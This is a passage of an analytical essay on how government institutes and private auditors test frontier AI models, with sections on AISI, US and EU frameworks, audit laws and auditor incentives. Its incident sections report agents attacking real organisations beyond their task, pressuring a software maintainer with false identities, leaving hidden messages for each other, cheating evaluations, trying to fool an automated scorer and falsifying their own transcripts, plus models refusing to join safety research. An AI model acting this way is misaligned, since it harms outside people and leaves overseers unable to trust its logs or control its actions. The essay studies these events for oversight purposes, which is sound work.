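so the testers would miss the ability about a third of the time, and a real attacker can try more than ten times. The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual caps changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. An institute that economises on computing may therefore underrate a model.

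A score can also be too high, so the testers have to review what the model did. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the protected data through a flaw in the test has shown some ability, though perhaps not the one the testers meant to measure.

Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which needs them early enough to change something before release, and to the government, which needs to know about any threat to national security. The public usually gets less. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* profiled AISI, the institute had evaluated 22 models but had published only two detailed evaluations. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to break the 22 models' safeguards and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model's safeguards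 failed at least once. These results are useful for understanding the industry, but because the models were anonymous, a hospital could not use them to decide which one to buy.

### What the institutes have found

AISI has since named models more often. Its publications in 2026 include these results:

| Published | Models | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Four frontier models | Do they sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants? | No confirmed case |
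| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Can it carry out a simulated cyberattack in many steps? | Yes; the second model to complete one |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight | How far behind the best closed models are they on cyber tasks? | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Kimi K3, tested jointly with CAISI | How do its cyber abilities compare? | Behind the leading closed US models |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Does it attack software outside its task, in simulations? | More often than earlier OpenAI models |

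Comparing open-weight and closed models is a good example of what a public tester can offer. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between them. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so defenders have roughly that long between an ability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in one that anyone can run without safeguards. Measuring the gap requires giving the same tests to models from competing companies. A private group can do this with released models, but it may struggle to get unreleased models from several rivals at once.

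The sabotage result is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the safety research and so had fewer chances to sabotage it.

CAISI has published little about its testing in 2026, partly because officials told it in June to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared on AISI's website in July.

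### Consent, a voluntary framework and a legal power

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it that power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective but warn that it depends on the companies' goodwill. Events in September 2026 showed that it also depends on the goodwill of the White House.

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and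 Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, presents this as a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so a request of that length, made at the right moment, could keep AISI away from a model until after its release without anyone breaking a law.

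In the United States, testing rests on agreements with CAISI and on an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order sets up a voluntary procedure with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
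2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The length is a compromise between the 90 days that a May draft allowed at most and the 14 that some industry officials wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

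The order is narrow. Its threshold concerns cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The order also gives the central role to the security agencies and the Treasury. It doesn't name CAISI, whose parent agency takes part only as a consultant. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a term it does not clearly define. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering in August whether to include open-weight models.

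The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer has not supplied enough information to judge its compliance with the Act, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

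The Act therefore provides for both arrangements that Stein and colleagues recommend for critical risks. Its original timetable gave the Commission this power from 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to learn how well it works. The power is also closer to investigation than to routine testing before release, because the AI Office needs a reason to use it and the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market.

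| | AISI | US framework | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with developers | Executive order | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes |
| Timing | Often before release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When documents fall short or a systemic risk needs investigation |
| Main subject | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities; conduct of AI agents | Cyber abilities | Compliance with the Act; systemic risk |

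The three should not be ranked by legal power alone. AISI has the weakest legal position but probably the best-known tests, because developers have given it early access and it has had three years to practise. Developers who cooperate voluntarily can also provide help that is hard to require by law, such as an engineer's explanation of why a model behaves oddly. But a tester that needs an invitation has a reason to soften its criticism, and the company with the most to hide is the least likely to invite it. A sensible law would probably keep the voluntary cooperation and add a power to compel access when cooperation fails. AISI is not asking for new duties on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards.

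### Independence from companies and from politicians

A public tester takes no fee from the developer and has a duty to the public, whereas a private auditor's duties depend largely on its contract. A public tester can also use secret intelligence. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use such intelligence when assessing national security risks. A private firm may know just as much about AI but would not normally know which hostile groups are trying to use it, or for what.

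None of this protects the tester from its own government. The orders to CAISI and the request to withhold models from AISI both came from politicians or their staff, and neither was related to the quality of the tests. A government may want a favourable result for a company that supplies its army, or an unfavourable one for a company that has annoyed it. There is no public evidence that American officials have altered a test result for such a reason, but outsiders could not easily tell if they had.

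In August 2026 the administration showed its testing framework to a handful of companies and told them it would not publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear who the "trusted partners" would be, or whether they could include foreign governments. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding the details. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued four federal agencies over the withheld details. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the non-profit complains that the public does not know how the framework works,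 who takes part, how the government selects companies or what legal authority it relies on.

There are decent reasons to keep the test material in such a framework secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, and a detailed threshold for dangerous cyber abilities might interest an attacker. These reasons hardly apply to the list of participants, the legal basis or the procedure for settling disagreements, all of which the government could publish without revealing any questions.

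The secrecy could also reduce participation, because the framework is voluntary. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Those companies are likely to be smaller or newer developers, which the government presumably knows least about.

AISI is part of a government department too, and British ministers have ambitions for the AI industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British assurance firms become trusted suppliers and win public contracts. They admit this would need a political decision to widen its mandate. The idea has some merit because nobody in government knows the field better. But an institute that promotes private testers would find it awkward to expose a bad one, so if AISI takes on this role, another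 body should supervise those firms.

A public tester would be better protected if its head had a fixed term, the law set out when it must publish, and ministers had to put any instruction about a particular model in writing. None of these measures would have stopped the White House from asking American companies to withhold their models from a foreign institute. A British law might not have helped much either, if the companies had to choose between the two governments.

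### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most serious known failure happened during a routine test. In late July 2026 it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and it ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. The agents had access to the open internet, which AISI had allowed on purpose so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers' cyber classifiers were off. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and the developer's own review, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), together give these figures:

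| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone's vigilance.

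Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's behaviour may therefore explain part of the total.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring for this evaluation.

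AISI blamed several things besides the models' persistence. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised mainly by the lack of network restrictions. Since the filters were also off, the agents' attacks on real targets did not surprise him.

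The set-up does not explain everything, however, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This matters for both public and private testers, who might otherwise dismiss such behaviour.

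AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, which testers must now justify each time. It introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. It also reconsidered how it designs evaluations, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its task. With help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. The tighter controls may make the tests a little less realistic, and so more likely to miss an ability, but that seems acceptable if it prevents attacks on third parties.

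AISI handled the aftermath well. It published its account a week after the discovery, told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted other people affected. But it had reasons to be more careful before the incident. In April it had reported that an agent inside one of its own sealed test environments had identified the organisation running the test and one of the operators. It published its findings on cheating a week before the alarm. All of its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, so an outsider reviewing its procedures in early July could reasonably have asked why this one did not.

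A public tester therefore needs to be audited too, particularly when it runs the strongest models with the safeguards off. After the incident, AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review and that they were still settling the scope. METR has the skills for this, but AISI chose its own reviewer and was negotiating the scope with it, as a developer does when it hires an auditor. It would be better if Parliament or another public body appointed the reviewer, or if an institute in another country did the review. In either case, the reviewer would have the right to see the test logs and to publish its conclusions without AISI's approval.

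## Audits by private organisations that developers hire

An outside organisation can do three jobs for a developer. It can test a model to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. It can carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Or it can assess whether the framework is adequate, meaning that it would keep the risk acceptable if everyone in the company followed it. People call all three jobs audits, so a developer can truthfully announce that it has passed an audit even if nobody has assessed whether its framework is adequate.

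### Following a framework that is not good enough

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model with 200 questions about dangerous biology. A model that scores below 80 per cent may go on sale with ordinary safeguards, while one that scores 80 or above needs special filters and the chief executive's approval. A new model scores 74 per cent, and the developer releases it. The compliance auditor finds the test logs, confirms that staff used the right questions and the right version of the model, sees that the responsible manager signed the form, and passes the developer.

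An auditor judging adequacy would ask where the 80 per cent came from. Perhaps the developer picked a round number, and untrained people already get dangerous help from models that score 60 per cent. Or perhaps it tested a version that refuses dangerous questions and counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the score is a poor measure of what the model knows. In either case, the developer would fail the audit even though it followed its rules exactly, because the rules were bad.

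A rival sets its limit at 40 per cent and promises outsiders 30 days to test each model, but gives them only 25. It fails the compliance audit, although its model is probably safer. If a government requires only compliance audits, companies have a reason to promise less.

There is still a good case for starting with compliance. The question is narrow, the evidence is mostly in the company's records, and auditors in other industries routinely do similar work. Judging adequacy, by contrast, requires a view on how much risk is acceptable, which is partly political. But compliance audits are much more useful if something else, such as a legal minimum, stops companies from weakening their frameworks.

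### Rules on testing

Most of the demand for private audits comes from four documents from 2025 and 2026: an Illinois law, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*; a bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026); the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign; and a White House accord with six companies.

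Only the EU code clearly requires outside tests of models. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its models for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through a full risk assessment, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

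Both exceptions are reasonable, since good evaluators are scarce and a model that has barely changed has little need for weeks of evaluation. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, so the exceptions will work well only if the EU AI Office asks to see the evidence. The code is also broader than American state law. Brundage and colleagues judge that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour by models and information security, while the laws of California and New York cover the first two only in part.

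The American documents mostly require disclosure. In Illinois, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The House bill imposes a similar duty and goes slightly further by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk and the safeguards. Neither document specifies how much time outside evaluators get or how deeply they can examine the model.

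### Compliance audits in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

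The auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations under the law and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure that it does. These obligations include publishing a framework, complying with it, and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency.

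The framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the audit, as Levi and colleagues describe it, doesn't require anyone to assess whether those thresholds are sensible. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but none yet exist specifically for frontier AI. The first auditors will probably borrow from accounting and information security, and their choices may become the standard by default. They will also have little history to examine under the Illinois law, because developers' duties to have a framework and to have an audit begin on the same day. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit first.

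The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Developers are likely to care more about the embarrassment of a bad report, or of having none, than about the fine.

The federal bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, divides developers of models above the same computing threshold into tiers:

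| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Required of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment of adequacy |

A developer must meet both financial conditions to enter a tier. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would therefore need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois. A company with annual revenue of $600 million that spent $800 million on AI over three years would need one in Illinois but not under the bill. The federal approach seems better, because spending on AI is a better guide than sales to what a developer's models can do.

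The House bill is also more specific about the audit report. The auditor must describe material deviations from the framework and the developer's reasons for them, list everyone who worked on the audit, and explain the methods. The report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. This is a useful addition because a safety officer without that power could still complete the required paperwork. Each day of a violation carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that went without an audit for a year could owe up to $365 million.

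The bill would also limit how far a developer can lower its promises. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These requirements could change a lot if, for example, developers had to justify their threshold for biological risk with evidence, but would change little if developers only had to have one.

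If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit requirement would probably end. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and was written with SB 315 in mind. The company with revenue of $600 million in the example above would then need no audit. But the bill had not become law by the end of September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported then that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. Until that changes, audits are more likely to come from the Illinois law than from the federal bill.

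### Judging whether a framework is adequate

Of the four documents, only the federal bill clearly requires a private body to judge whether a developer's measures are adequate. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, for models used only internally as well as those released.

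The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must identify any serious weakness, recommend corrections and disclose any limits on what the IVO could examine. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would not have to retain an IVO until about a year and a half after enactment, even if an organisation got a licence the day after the rules were written.

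The standard the IVO would apply is the weakest part of the scheme. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk is defined roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

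Suppose that a model will bring benefits of $50 billion, and that the chance of its causing a cyberattack with $1 trillion of damage is 1 per cent. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

On a simple reading the model passes easily, although many people would find a 1 per cent chance of such an attack intolerable. It would fail if the chance were above 5 per cent. I doubt anyone could reliably tell 1 per cent from 6 per cent for an event that has never happened. The test also adds together benefits that go largely to the developer and its customers and harm that falls largely on other people.

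The bill lets each IVO propose its own measures when it applies for a licence, so a careful IVO could apply a stricter and more practical test. But two IVOs could then reach opposite verdicts on the same framework, and developers would soon learn which one was easier to satisfy. It would be better for the government to state how much risk it will tolerate and leave the private assessor to judge whether the developer's safeguards keep risk within that limit.

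### What the White House accord leaves open

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Staff monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
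- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

This is a sensible structure, similar to the one many banks use, but "working" can mean very different things. For a filter that is supposed to block questions about biological weapons, one auditor might confirm that it is switched on and that staff read its alerts, while another might spend a month trying to get past it. Both could report that the filter works, even though the first never tested whether it blocks those questions.

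The two-page accord does not specify what standard the auditor should use, how much the company must reveal, whether the report will be public, or what happens if the findings are bad. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

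Stan reports that, under the deadlines that followed in December, each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place. An auditor could therefore start a month before there are any agreed standards to check. This might turn out well if the companies ask their auditors to criticise the draft standards, but it might also mean that they choose auditors before anyone has described the job.

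### How much confidence an audit gives

Two auditors can answer the same question with very different amounts of evidence. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues use, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), make the difference visible:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus word probabilities; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
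| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; safety documents; computing records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
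| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where the auditor stops relying mainly on what the company says and gathers direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. An AAL-1 report might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, while an AAL-2 report might confirm that the company ran its tests as described and followed its rules for release.

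Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the current minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. This second group might consist of companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

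In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but considered both dates quite uncertain.

The levels don't determine which job the auditor does, but some levels are poorly suited to some jobs. An AAL-1 audit concentrates on one model and relies on the company's documents, so it could hardly establish whether a large company follows its framework in practice. The compliance audits in Illinois and in the federal bill would need something close to AAL-2, though neither text mentions the levels. A government that adopts such a law should state the level it expects. Otherwise, a developer could meet the duty by hiring an auditor to read its documents for three weeks and hold a few undemanding interviews.

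An audit can also go out of date. If a developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter a week after the auditor leaves, a sound conclusion can become misleading. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose reviewing governance periodically, examining major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring models' behaviour continuously. An annual audit suits the governance review much better than the other two tasks.

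Private tests before release have often been limited by these standards. Apollo Research's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was shorter than the usual AAL-1 audit. A few days of testing may be enough to find an obvious danger, but such a short test gives little reason to believe that a model has no hidden dangers.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The most revealing private assessment of 2026 followed an incident involving OpenAI. In July, the company gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models.

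OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them did. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched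 on the transcript check.

The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, they succeeded in places, making it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale and aimed at deceiving the scorer. But an auditor who relies on a developer's logs now has to consider whether a model has altered them, even if the developer is honest.

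The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back to run more experiments and fill gaps in the data. They read unredacted transcripts, which is more than most outside testers see, but they could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either.

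Because there was so much material, METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. One agent's summary failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. Readers who discussed the work on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, said that most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the incident. It is uncomfortable to rely on a model that was involved, though three people could not have read all the material in six days.

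METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it valued that use at about $400,000. That alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit.

The investigation does not match any one assurance level, because it gave more insight into the agents' reasoning than AAL-1 normally would but covered far less of the company than AAL-2. It also did not do two of the three audit jobs. OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The public learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had followed its framework or whether the framework would prevent a repetition.

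### Can an invited auditor be independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It also limited the published version to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. To protect itself, METR stated on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because readers at least learn whether something important is missing.

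One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR next time. Other readers objected to the short time, the fixed questions and the missing model. These criticisms are largely fair, but the report is hardly a whitewash, since it describes hundreds of a company's agents conspiring to cheat and attacking an outside business. The commenter who denied its independence still thought the investigators had done a great job with the terms they were given.

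Developers have a reasonable case for keeping audits voluntary. A willing company helps its auditors, and the work can be done quickly. METR arrived at OpenAI about two weeks after the attack and published its report four weeks later, which a public inquiry would struggle to match. Duball reports that at the signing of the White House accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the commitments as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

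Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees. He argued in a comment to NPR, quoted by Duball, that the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. This goes beyond the evidence, since outside testers have already led companies to fix some problems without a law requiring it. But a voluntary audit depends on the company's cooperation, even when the findings could hurt the company most.

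The dispute over Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators is similar. Dario Amodei wants the company to keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, though not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a company which starts by reserving such a right has already lost the game on safety. That seems too strong, because some details would help thieves or attackers. Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. Her worry is harder to answer, because a company can nearly always find a respectable reason to call an embarrassing detail proprietary.

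The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this pressure influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove much of that pressure, because the company could no longer refuse the next visit.

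## Who chooses and pays the private auditor

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but its hope of being invited back influenced some of its drafting. A commercial auditor has more at stake because the company it examines usually decides whether to hire it again.

### How leniency wins contracts

Suppose a frontier developer chooses and pays its auditor from among several firms. A critical report may force the developer to delay a release or answer awkward questions from customers, so the next year it looks for another firm. It doesn't have to ask for leniency, because it can see from published reports which firms find few problems. Lenient firms win more work, and strict ones lose clients or become more lenient. More competition makes this worse, because the developer can replace a strict firm more easily. Competition can also push prices down, and an auditor that has already settled on a mild conclusion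 can save money by running fewer tests.

This can happen without anyone lying. An auditor can accept a narrow scope, describe a serious weakness as minor, or stop looking once the results seem good enough.

For example, suppose an audit firm has found a weakness and could either report it fully or play it down. Keeping the client would bring the firm $1 million in profit over the next few years. It puts the chance of renewal at 90 per cent after a mild report and 50 per cent after a critical one, so a mild report is worth

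(0.9 − 0.5) × $1,000,000 = $400,000

There is also a 5 per cent chance that the truth comes out and costs the firm $5 million in penalties and lost clients:

0.05 × $5,000,000 = $250,000

The firm is therefore $150,000 better off if it plays the weakness down. Reporting it honestly would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 8 per cent, or the loss above $8 million.

If no other firm could do the audit, the developer might be 85 per cent likely to renew the contract even after a critical report. A mild report would then gain the firm only $50,000, and it would do better to report honestly. A new firm without much of a reputation has more reason to be lenient than an established one. If exposure would cost it only $1 million, its expected loss is $50,000.

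### Car inspections in New York

Drivers in New York State choose who tests their car's emissions, much as a developer chooses its auditor. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Stations cannot compete on price, because the state fixes it at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. But many stations also repair cars, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the following year.

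Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, this means roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed. The first rival had about three times that effect.

The researchers could not observe cheating directly, but the pattern is hard to explain without it. Rivals had no effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. They also made almost no difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate. Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, which fits the example of the new audit firm.

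New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but the threat of losing a licence evidently did not remove the incentive.

We can infer little about AI from the size of the effect, because a few developers would hire a few auditors. An AI auditor with three clients of equal size risks a third of its revenue by failing one, while a smog station that fails a car risks one customer among thousands. On the other hand, far more people will read an audit of OpenAI than a smog certificate. The finding about older cars probably applies best to AI. A benchmark run with complete logs is fairly hard to manipulate, but an expert's opinion that a safeguard is "adequate" leaves much more room for leniency.

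### Bond ratings after 1974

Credit rating agencies are a closer match in that there are few of them. An agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

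When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

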